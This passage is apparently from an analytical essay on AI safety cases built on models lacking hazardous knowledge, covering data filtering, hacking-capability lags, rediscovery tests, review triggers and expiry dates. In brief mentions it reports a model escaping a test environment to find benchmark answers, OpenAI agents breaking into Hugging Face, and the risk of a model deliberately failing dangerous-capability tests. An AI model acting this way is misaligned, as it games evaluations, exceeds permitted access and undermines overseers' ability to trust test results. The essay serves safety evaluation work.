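| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Filtered biology data, plus tests after hostile fine-tuning | Still in use, but much stronger open-weight models now exist |
| October 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less hacking data in the later stages of training | Matches a leading model from June 2026 on some hacking tests |

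A company that loses confidence in a claim about an old model has little reason to announce it, so some of these claims may have failed earlier than the public record suggests.

### Models that were too weak to be dangerous

Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies were justifying their releases. Lawrence Chan of METR said that they implicitly relied on low benchmark scores, on the reasoning that a model that did badly on biology questions could give little help to someone making a bioweapon. But scores were rising fast. Lab-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,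 predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

In biology, such arguments stopped holding within months. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2, the lower of two safety standards, because it judged that the model could not give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. On 22 May it launched Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 because it could no longer rule this out. In April OpenAI rated o3 below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High.

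Each company made the claim for one more model and had to drop it about three months later. The argument had also supported their earlier releases since late 2023, when both adopted formal risk frameworks, so it lasted under two years as a general policy.

Neither company had shown that its new model was dangerous. Both called the change a precaution, and the old argument may still have been true. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who used the leading models of summer 2025 completed the core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. But a safety case needs positive evidence, so the companies were right to drop the argument once they could no longer support it.

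They also had another argument to replace it, which Chan described as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". This is a control argument, and it works only if the developer runs the model itself.

### Open models with something missing

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after it stopped claiming inability in biology for its best hosted model. It could still claim inability for gpt-oss because that model was weaker.

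The company had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data. Its researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and let it browse the web for the biology tests. The copy still did worse than o3, and it was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time.

This test is much stronger evidence than a closed-book exam because it tests several premises together. The model had extra training, could reason about the problem and could look things up. But the browsing software, fine-tuning data and published literature were those available in summer 2025.

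The comparison with other open-weight models has held up better. Someone looking for a dangerous model to download in December 2026 has little reason to pick gpt-oss, because far more capable ones are available. Even if gpt-oss still lacks the knowledge it was missing at release, that may therefore protect hardly anyone.

For the two biology models in the table, developers made narrower claims about particular kinds of data, which a newer general-purpose model doesn't refute. The claim about Evo 2 was instead undermined within a year of the model's release, because the model could easily relearn the missing knowledge.

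### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

The most recent claim comes from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as in the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of overall ability.

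Moonshot had found that its model got steadily better at attacking software as the later stages of training grew. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed this skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the initial training on general text and the final practice on tasks, and in reinforcement learning the developer rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

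Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other models.

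| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But without the filter, the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score, and filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Percentage points understate differences between scores near 100%. On a log-odds scale, which corrects for this, filtering reduced the gain by a little over a quarter.

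AsiaOne's headline *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) could therefore mislead people. The new model solved more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor, and the article mentions further down that it did better. "Curbed" here means that the model improved less than it would have without the filter.

Filtering might have been more effective if Moonshot had started it earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept K3's hacking knowledge, and the filter could only stop it from learning more. Roland and colleagues, who found that filtering works better in larger models, left cybersecurity data out of training from the beginning. They also measured how well a model predicts text, not how often it breaks into systems, so the Kimi result doesn't contradict theirs.

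The result does count against premise 5, that the harmful task fails without the missing knowledge. To attack a program, a model has to read a lot of code closely and work out how the code behaves when something unexpected happens. These are ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed few facts from memory. A filter probably has more effect on a task that depends on an obscure measurement.

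A capable agent may also search for information it lacks. Constantin notes that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment and searched online for a benchmark's answers.

### A claim about the frontier

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that had been publicly available for at least three months. It didn't claim that the model was incapable of hacking. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

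On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's model before filtering and below it afterward, which fits this aim. Moonshot may also have had other reasons, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

Unlike a claim that a model can't do something, a claim that it is less capable than frontier models can stay true for years while the danger grows, because the frontier models keep improving. A hospital with outdated software is no safer from an open-weight model just because a more capable model exists.

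In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The two models were released four months apart, which roughly supports what Moonshot said about closed models. But AISI also found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, so the release raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download, despite the filtering.

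The comparison did not include an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, so we can't tell how much the filter reduced the model's performance on these ranges. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on the general index but did not complete AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra solved a range that AISI also described as its hardest. This is a hint that the filter weakened hacking ability in particular, but Moonshot's models may simply be worse at long attacks.

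### A toy calculation

Better reasoning and new publications both weaken a safety argument, and together they weaken it more than one might expect. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a harmful result needs k missing steps, and that a model recovers each of them independently with probability p. Its chance of recovering them all is:

P = pᵏ

For p, we can borrow two rates from *Reconstruction*, the benchmark that asked models to guess the core idea of a paper from its references. The best single model's hypotheses matched about 15% of the time, and those from a pipeline of four models about 36%. With three steps in the chain, the chances are:

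| Chance of recovering each missing step | All three steps missing | One of the three published |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 36% | 4.7% | 13% |

Better reasoning alone makes success about 14 times as likely, because it improves the chance of completing each of the three steps. Publishing one step makes success about seven times as likely for the weaker reasoner, since a 15% chance becomes a certainty. With both changes, success is about 38 times as likely as at the start. A developer who worked out the two increases separately and added both to the starting chance would predict a 6.6% chance of success, about half the actual 13%.

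The effect is larger for longer chains. With six missing steps, the same improvement in reasoning raises the chance from about 0.001% to 0.2%, or 190-fold. So the arguments that look safest because many steps are missing can also weaken fastest in relative terms.

None of these figures estimates a real risk, because p is only how often one short summary matched the idea in another, and a user who has the right idea may still lack the details, materials and skill. The two rates also come from different systems working on the same papers, not from an older model and its successor.

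If the user can check only the final answer but can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of success with all three steps missing rises from 0.3% to 6.5% for the weaker reasoner and from 4.7% to 62% for the stronger one. Real attempts share mistakes, so the figures for 20 attempts are too high.

Checking each step separately also helps, mainly the weaker reasoner. *Reconstruction* reports that at least one of a system's five guesses matched 55% of the time for the single model and 57% for the pipeline. If a user could test all five guesses at every step, the chance of completing three steps would be 17% with the single model and 19% with the pipeline.

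A model's chance of working out one step may also depend on whether it can work out the others. If a model that can work out one step can always work out the other two, its chance of recovering all three at p = 0.36 is 36%. If the steps need such different abilities that a model good at one is bad at another, the chance could be close to zero. A developer would have to know a lot about the missing steps to say which case applies, and probably couldn't publish the details.

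### How fast the models are changing

Hacking tests provide some of the clearest recent evidence of how quickly dangerous capabilities are advancing. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulated networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

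A safety case based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have been correct for that model but no longer valid for its successor. A pass-or-fail score gives little warning of such a jump in capability, so a developer would learn more from how far each attempt got before it failed.

Open-weight models have also improved quickly. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that it still completed a simulated network attack. Just over three months later, K3.1 Pro had raised Moonshot's exploit score from 33.3% to 81.0%, even with the filtering.

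Several estimates exist of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones at hacking:

| Source | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months by release date, 5 by publication of the weights |

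The first two estimates come from AISI. The third comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combines test results into a single index. The figures in the last row are only the time between the releases of Claude Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. Results vary by test, so the estimates do not show a steady trend from one row to the next.

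### Which lifetimes are plausible

As a rough guide, these lags suggest that once a closed model can carry out a hacking attack, the claim that no freely available model can do it will probably hold for some months, but perhaps not for a year. The lags don't measure how long it takes for the first closed model to gain that ability. Zero Energy suggests that this can happen between one model and the next.

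A filter could make the argument last longer for the model it applies to. But users can switch to another developer's model, so a filter protects the public only if every comparable open-weight model has a similar gap in its knowledge. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test, so even if Moonshot had filtered out far more, an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead.

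The evidence for biology is thinner. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on general inability in biology between May and July 2025. If open-weight models were as far behind in biology as they then were in hacking, the best of them would have reached a similar level between about November 2025 and May 2026. This extrapolation estimates when they reached the level that made two companies uncertain, not when they became dangerous. A filtered model might also have reached that level later than its general ability would suggest.

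Claims that rest on unpublished measurements could last much longer, as some secrets in other fields did, but once the data is public, cheap fine-tuning can invalidate them.

This short record fits O'Brien's later view that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. Filtering could plausibly work for months if a model can fill the gap in its knowledge with general programming skill, as Kimi apparently did, and for years if filling the gap requires new laboratory work and whoever does it keeps the results private. The longer estimate is still a guess, because no developer has yet tracked a filtered model for several years with current tools and literature.

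## What events should trigger a re-evaluation?

A re-evaluation trigger is an observable event that requires someone to re-examine a safety argument. The knowledge-absence argument needs several triggers because different events undermine its five premises. If the only trigger is the training of a bigger model, nobody has to re-examine the argument when a journal publishes the missing measurement.

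| Premise | Event that should trigger a review | Who could notice first | How soon | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The filter caught the material | An audit finds a missed document, or experts recognise a new hazard | The developer | Days, if it kept the training data | Harmless documents, and ones that taught the model nothing |
| 2. The weights lack it | Relearning becomes much cheaper | Anyone who has the weights | Days to months | Models that have relearned only a subject's style |
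| 3. The model cannot work it out | Higher scores on reasoning or rediscovery tests | The developer, then outside testers | Before release, for a new model | Remembered answers, or progress only in mathematics and code |
| 4. Nobody can readily supply it | A new search tool or a relevant publication | Whoever adds the tool, or experts in the subject | The same day, or never | Repeats of known facts, and papers that are wrong |
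| 5. Without it, the task fails | People or models succeed without the knowledge | Researchers who run trials, or incident investigators | Often months | Tests that are easier than the real task |

Usually only the developer can search the training data for documents that the filter missed. Outsiders can at most notice signs of them in the model's output, such as a vintage model describing the United Nations. Audits also produce many false alarms, since more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged were harmless. When an audit finds a document that the filter did miss, the developer can test the model on its contents. If the model has learned nothing from it, premise 2 still holds.

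For premise 2, the trigger should be a fall in the total cost of relearning, including the data, rather than in the price of computing alone. The computing needed to restore the largest filtered protein model already cost less than $80, so a fall to $8 would hardly matter. It would matter much more if somebody published a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning or uploaded a copy of the model that had already relearned the subject.

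A higher reasoning score usually comes from a new model, which needs its own safety argument anyway. But if the improvement came from better scaffolding, users can often run that scaffolding with older models, so the developer should re-evaluate the safety arguments for those models too.

The trigger for publications is the hardest to operate. Whoever monitors the literature has to know what knowledge the developer removed and which findings would make it easier to recover. A list of these would help an attacker, so only a few vetted experts could hold it. They would need software to sort the papers, and it would make mistakes. arXiv receives about 40,000 submissions a month, so software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would send the experts about 40 irrelevant papers a month from that server alone. The experts could handle that many, but it would be a larger problem if the software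 missed a relevant paper because it supplied only an intermediate step.

Evidence against premise 5 can arrive late. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came out in 2026, when newer models were already in use. Tests of hacking ability can be quicker because a computer can score the attempts, so Moonshot could find out before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro that filtering had removed little of the model's hacking ability.

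### A rediscovery test

A trigger for premise 3 needs a test of how far a model can reason its way back to missing knowledge. *Reconstruction* measures something close to this, but its models could have remembered some of the papers, and a matching idea might not have worked. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a stricter test. Yang wants to find out whether language models can discover things or only recall them, and has not yet run the experiment. It would go like this:

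1. Choose a known result that a computer can check, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List its "forget-closure", which contains every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results behind it, and the chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it.
3. Use unlearning to remove everything on the list from the model.
4. Check that the knowledge is gone. Ask reworded and indirect questions, look for traces in the model's internal activity, and see whether a little fine-tuning brings it back.
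5. Give the model only permitted basic facts and tools, and ask it to derive the result.
6. Have a proof checker or a set of hidden tests judge the answer.

The forget-closure runs in the opposite direction from the deductive closure, because it contains what leads to a result.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. The obvious method compares the word with the text at every position and starts again after each mismatch. The algorithm avoids this by using repetition inside the word. Suppose it is looking for "ababac" and has matched "ababa", but the next letter doesn't match. The last three letters it matched, "aba", are also the first three letters of the word, so it can continue from the word's fourth letter without rereading any text. For a word of 1,000 letters in a text of a million, the obvious method takes up to about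 a billion comparisons, while this one takes at most a few million.

The hidden tests would therefore check speed as well as correctness. A program that finds the word slowly has not rediscovered anything, but one that finds it quickly should count as a success for a safety test even if it uses a different method, since any method that works defeats premise 3.

Yang's definition can't apply literally. If the tester removed everything that the result follows from, the model would have nothing to derive it from. Some basics have to stay, and somebody has to decide where the removal stops. That decision sets the difficulty of the test. If K′ is the knowledge that remains, then in the earlier notation for derivations of at most d steps, the result T is at distance d if:

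T is in Ω(K′, R, d) but not in Ω(K′, R, d − 1)

Yang seems too optimistic in expecting even small pilots to give a decisive answer. A pilot may succeed because the model draws on knowledge that the unlearning hid rather than removed, or fail because the removal damaged the model, as Wang and colleagues' most thorough deletions did.

As a control for memory, a tester could change one of the axioms so that a different theorem follows. A model that reasons should reach the new theorem, while one that remembers will tend to recite the old one. As a control for damage, the tester could give the model invented problems of similar length before and after the removal. If the model gets much worse at them, its failure to derive the theorem means little. Testers could also avoid unlearning by using results that their discoverers haven't published yet, but those are scarce, and each works only until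 it is published.

### Estimating a model's reach

A single rediscovery test shows whether a model can cross one gap. A series of tests at increasing distances could show how its success falls off, without any hazardous content. With the word-search algorithm, the series might look like this:

| What the tester removes | What the model then has to do |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's name and code | Turn a known idea into a program |
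| Also the idea of using repeats inside the word | Notice that the repeats save work |
| Also every other fast search method | Notice this without a similar method to copy |
| Also everything about searching text | Start from general programming |

The tester would repeat this with many results from several subjects and plot the success rate against distance. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the success rate at distance d is pᵈ, as in the earlier toy calculation. If we define the model's reach as the distance at which it still succeeds 5% of the time, then:

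reach = ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

| Success rate per step | Reach |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13 steps |
| 90% | 28 steps |
| 95% | 58 steps |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the model's reach. Suppose vetted experts judge, without showing the result to any model, that a hazardous result is 28 steps away from what the model knows. A trigger at 26 steps would go off when the model got 89.1% of steps right, and the hazardous result would come within reach at 89.9%, which leaves almost no warning. A trigger at 14 steps would go off at about 81%. The developer should therefore place the trigger at a fraction of the distance, perhaps half, instead of a few steps short.

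The experts' 28 steps describe the shortest route they know. A shorter one may exist, so their error can only make the model look safer than it is. New publications also shorten the route, so someone has to repeat the estimate as the literature grows. Steps in different subjects also aren't equally hard. Models can practise on problems that a computer checks, so a series built from theorems and algorithms may overestimate their reach in biology. It may also underestimate that reach where biology needs only a few easy steps that look long on paper.

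A misaligned model might also recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately fail it, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. No series of this kind applies to manual skill or to facts that somebody has to measure.

### Is a failed test worth anything?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more generally that tests can establish only the minimum a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might pick up what it lacks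 from text in its input.

Testing can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI accepts much of this point. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. In *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, METR asks testers to fine-tune the model and connect it to the best available tools before they conclude that it can't do a task. These steps narrow the gap between what testers find and what the model can do, but they can't close it.

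A trigger needs much less than an upper bound, though. It only has to give someone a good reason to look again. Let q be the probability that the safety argument has failed, L the loss that a timely review would prevent, and C the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if:

q × L > C

If a review costs $100,000 and could prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth doing whenever q, the probability that it prevents the loss, is above 0.1%. A rising test score can easily justify a probability that high without proving anything about the model's limits.

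With a bar as low as 0.1%, 999 out of 1,000 alarms will be false, and people stop taking alarms seriously long before false alarms are that common. It would help to run a quick check first and do a full review only if the check finds a possible problem. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. It first judged that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability, so it ran more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had reached that level.

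Anthropic went further in November and acted on a forecast. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing which states that Anthropic considered this threshold met "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about future models, and this is how an early warning should work.

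Barnett and Thiergart have a reply to this too. Early warning assumes that weaker, "precursor" abilities appear before the dangerous one and leave enough time to react. Both might appear together, or the gap might be shorter than the interval between tests. They note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly discussed a safety buffer of this kind. The least warning a developer can expect is:

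warning = gap between precursor and danger − interval between tests − time to analyse the results

If developers test every six months and take a month to analyze the results, a gap of less than seven months may give no warning. This is a realistic worry because in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to drop their claim of inability in biology about three months after last making it.

The objection is weaker for missing knowledge. A model that can complete a long derivation can normally complete its shorter parts, so the graded tests within one subject have a natural order, although a big jump between one model and the next could still skip several of them. Also, the triggers for premises 1 and 4, such as a missed document, a new dataset or a published measurement, mostly don't depend on how well anyone tests the model.

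The objection remains strong for open-weight models. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can rule out misuse only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that releasing the weights leaves testers with essentially no advantage.

### The rules now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI sets out its rules for updating its safety assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The table compares them with METR's template.

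| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | None | None | Four times more effective compute than the last model assessed |
| Elapsed time | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A decision every 6 months on whether to update | At least every 6 months |
| Capability | A significantly more capable or riskier model | A material change through further training | Scores above set limits |
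| New tools | Not named | New uses or integrations that materially raise risk | Not named |
| Outside publications | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing) or after six months of improvements made following the initial training. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The current policy instead relies on regular reports and on the company's judgement that a model is significantly more capable or risky. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, so the latest public report may describe a situation seven months old just before the next one appears.

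OpenAI also updates its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined", for example by further training, new integrations or serious incidents. These rules apply to models covered by the EU's AI Act. The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

A relevant publication could count as undermining the basis for accepting a risk, and OpenAI lists literature reviews among the sources for its risk assessments. But no one is required to check whether a paper has filled a particular gap. OpenAI could also miss the problem when it makes its six-monthly decision, because it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The capabilities of a model with fixed weights would count as unchanged after a journal publishes the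 missing fact, unless OpenAI includes what the model can do with the new paper. The decision also covers only OpenAI's most capable frontier models, which probably excludes an older open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI's middle tier of biological risk compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. If the baseline included everything on today's internet, each hazardous publication would make the model's contribution look smaller, since people could find the publication without the model. A fixed baseline at least partly avoids this.

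The lack of a publication trigger is less surprising for hosted models. Anthropic keeps classifiers and access controls on its models for the most dangerous biological and chemical uses, so its safety argument for those uses no longer depends on the models lacking the knowledge. Developers who release weights and rely mainly on a filter need such a trigger far more.

These rules are also changing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach to severe risks, which goes beyond what the law requires. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

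Under nearly all of these rules, the company that made the model also decides whether a trigger has been met. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports for making the company's decisions more transparent, but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Triggers based on public events, such as the release of a dataset, would be easier for outsiders to check.

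### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, the developer ties each claim to monitored indicators and re-evaluates the claim when an indicator crosses a set limit. With calendar-based reviews, the developer reassesses everything at once, whether or not anything has changed.

Suppose the chess developer from earlier claims that no public book teaches the King's Gambit to club players. The indicator is the number of such books, the limit is zero, and a librarian checks new titles every month. When a publisher releases such a book, the librarian reports it, and the developer re-evaluates the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. The closed-book exam results are still valid, so the developer has to repeat only the open-book tests, with the new book in the model's input.

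Re-evaluating a safety argument after release is closer to older engineering practice than assessing it once at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for arguing that a system is safe because nobody found a problem when testing it for release. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but their safety argument also rests on decisions made throughout development, and they keep reviewing it while the aircraft is in service.

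People can maintain a safety case without thinking about it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) cite the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. They also acknowledge critics who see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory method. Monitoring an indicator would be just as bureaucratic if nobody had the authority or time to act on it.

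AI developers already have some parts of a system for tying indicators to claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims and lists limitations, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. METR's template comes closest to linking indicators to claims. It lets a developer use lighter rules only while its models score below set limits for general ability, score below separate limits in hazardous subjects, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. Stricter rules apply as soon as any of these conditions fails.

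For a filtered model, the developer could attach the triggers in the table at the start of this section to the five premises. Separate limits for each premise would still miss some failures, because the effects of changes multiply. In the earlier toy calculation, better reasoning and one publication together made success 38 times as likely, but neither change alone would have exceeded a limit set at a twentyfold increase. So the developer also needs an indicator for the whole argument, such as a regular rediscovery test in which the model has the best current tools and literature.

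## Should the argument carry an expiry condition?

When a re-evaluation trigger is met, someone has to review the safety argument, but the developer can keep relying on it until the reviewer finds a fault. An expiry condition is a date or stated condition after which the argument no longer counts as valid unless the developer renews it.

The same event can be a trigger or an expiry condition. Suppose the chess model scores 10% on a test of coaching the King's Gambit. If that score is a trigger, the developer's staff have to find out why the model reached it. If it is an expiry condition, the developer can no longer cite the missing knowledge as a reason to think the model safe, and needs new evidence or another safeguard.

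The difference between a trigger and an expiry condition matters most when the evidence is unclear or nobody acts. Suppose a reviewer reports that six of 40 club players improved with the model's help, perhaps by chance. If the argument has only a trigger, critics have to show that it has failed, and six players aren't enough evidence for that. An expiry condition moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the argument still holds when the same result leaves that in doubt. The developer can search the training data and run more tests, which critics usually can't.

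Existing rules mostly work as triggers. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to track safety performance indicators, which can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The AI companies' frameworks also call for reviews and updates. Clymer and colleagues' safety cases come closer to having an expiry condition, because each covers only a set deployment window.

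### A date, a threshold, or both

The simplest expiry condition is a fixed date. Anyone can check it, and it works even if every test is bad. But the argument may fail before that date, even within a week of the developer signing it, and people have to roughly agree on how fast AI will advance to choose a sensible date.

A capability threshold avoids that dispute. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies in which a developer commits to particular protections if its models reach a particular dangerous ability. Painter, the policy director at METR, points out that people who think such abilities are far off have no reason to object, since the policy requires nothing of the company if they are right. However, a threshold works only if somebody runs the test and the test measures the right thing.

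With the third form, the argument ends on whichever comes first:

expiry = the earlier of the latest date and the day the model reaches the threshold

The threshold deals with sudden progress, and the date limits how long people can be misled by a poor test. The developer has to pay for a renewal even if nothing has changed, but an expiry condition with both seems clearly the best form for arguments based on missing knowledge, because a gap in knowledge can close suddenly or in ways that no test covers.

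### How cryptographers retire a cipher

NIST tells US federal agencies which cryptographic algorithms and key lengths they may use and until when, because attackers get faster computers and better methods. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of NIST's guide to these changes, define four statuses:

- Acceptable: agencies may use the algorithm.
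- Deprecated: they may still use it, but whoever owns the data has to examine the risk and decide whether to accept it.
- Disallowed: they may no longer use it for the stated purpose, such as encrypting new data.
- Legacy use: they may use it only on data that somebody protected earlier, for example to decrypt an old file.

NIST published its final schedule for public-key cryptography on 27 October 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the algorithms that a large quantum computer could break are deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. The deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). A June executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against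 Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems.

| Cryptography | Date |
|---|---|
| Triple DES, a strengthened form of DES, for encrypting data | Disallowed since 2024 |
| SHA-1, which makes digital fingerprints of data, for new protection | Disallowed after 2030 (2024 draft) |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
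| Agreeing on secret keys, in sensitive federal systems | Post-quantum by the end of 2030 |
| Digital signatures, in the same systems | Post-quantum by the end of 2031 |

The dates start from an estimate of how much work an attack takes. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* measures strength in bits. Breaking a cipher with X bits of security takes, on average:

2^(X − 1) × T

Here T is the time it takes to try one key. Attacking a 128-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as much work as attacking a 112-bit key. If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months, the extra 16 bits would protect data for another 24 years.

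The dates also depend on how long people need to switch. Past changes of this sort took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*), so NIST has to announce a deadline long before it expects an attack. The 2035 date, which comes from an earlier presidential memorandum, is a target for finishing the work, not a prediction of when a quantum computer will break RSA. No existing machine can do that. The five years between deprecation and disallowance give older equipment and lower-risk systems more time.

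NIST sometimes relaxes a date. It had long planned to end the use of 112-bit strength at the start of 2031. For signatures and key agreement, Barker and Roginsky's draft only deprecates that strength from then on, so that organisations can go straight to post-quantum algorithms instead of switching twice. The draft in effect combines the date with a threshold, since users will have to move to 128 bits if attacks on 112-bit strength become viable.

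Events overtook the October schedule within six weeks, but an organisation that followed only its dates would have seen no reason to hurry. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch faster, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on weaknesses in current cryptography. Their target for switching is the first half of 2027, at least three and a half years before NIST's deprecation date, and they plan to switch critical systems even earlier. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but the remedy suggests that NIST already planned to retire them.

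### Where the comparison fails

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits by counting the operations in the best known attack, and others can check the count. AI developers have no equivalent unit, and nobody can say with similar confidence how much work a model needs to derive a missing fact. Rediscovery tests could give only a rough estimate.

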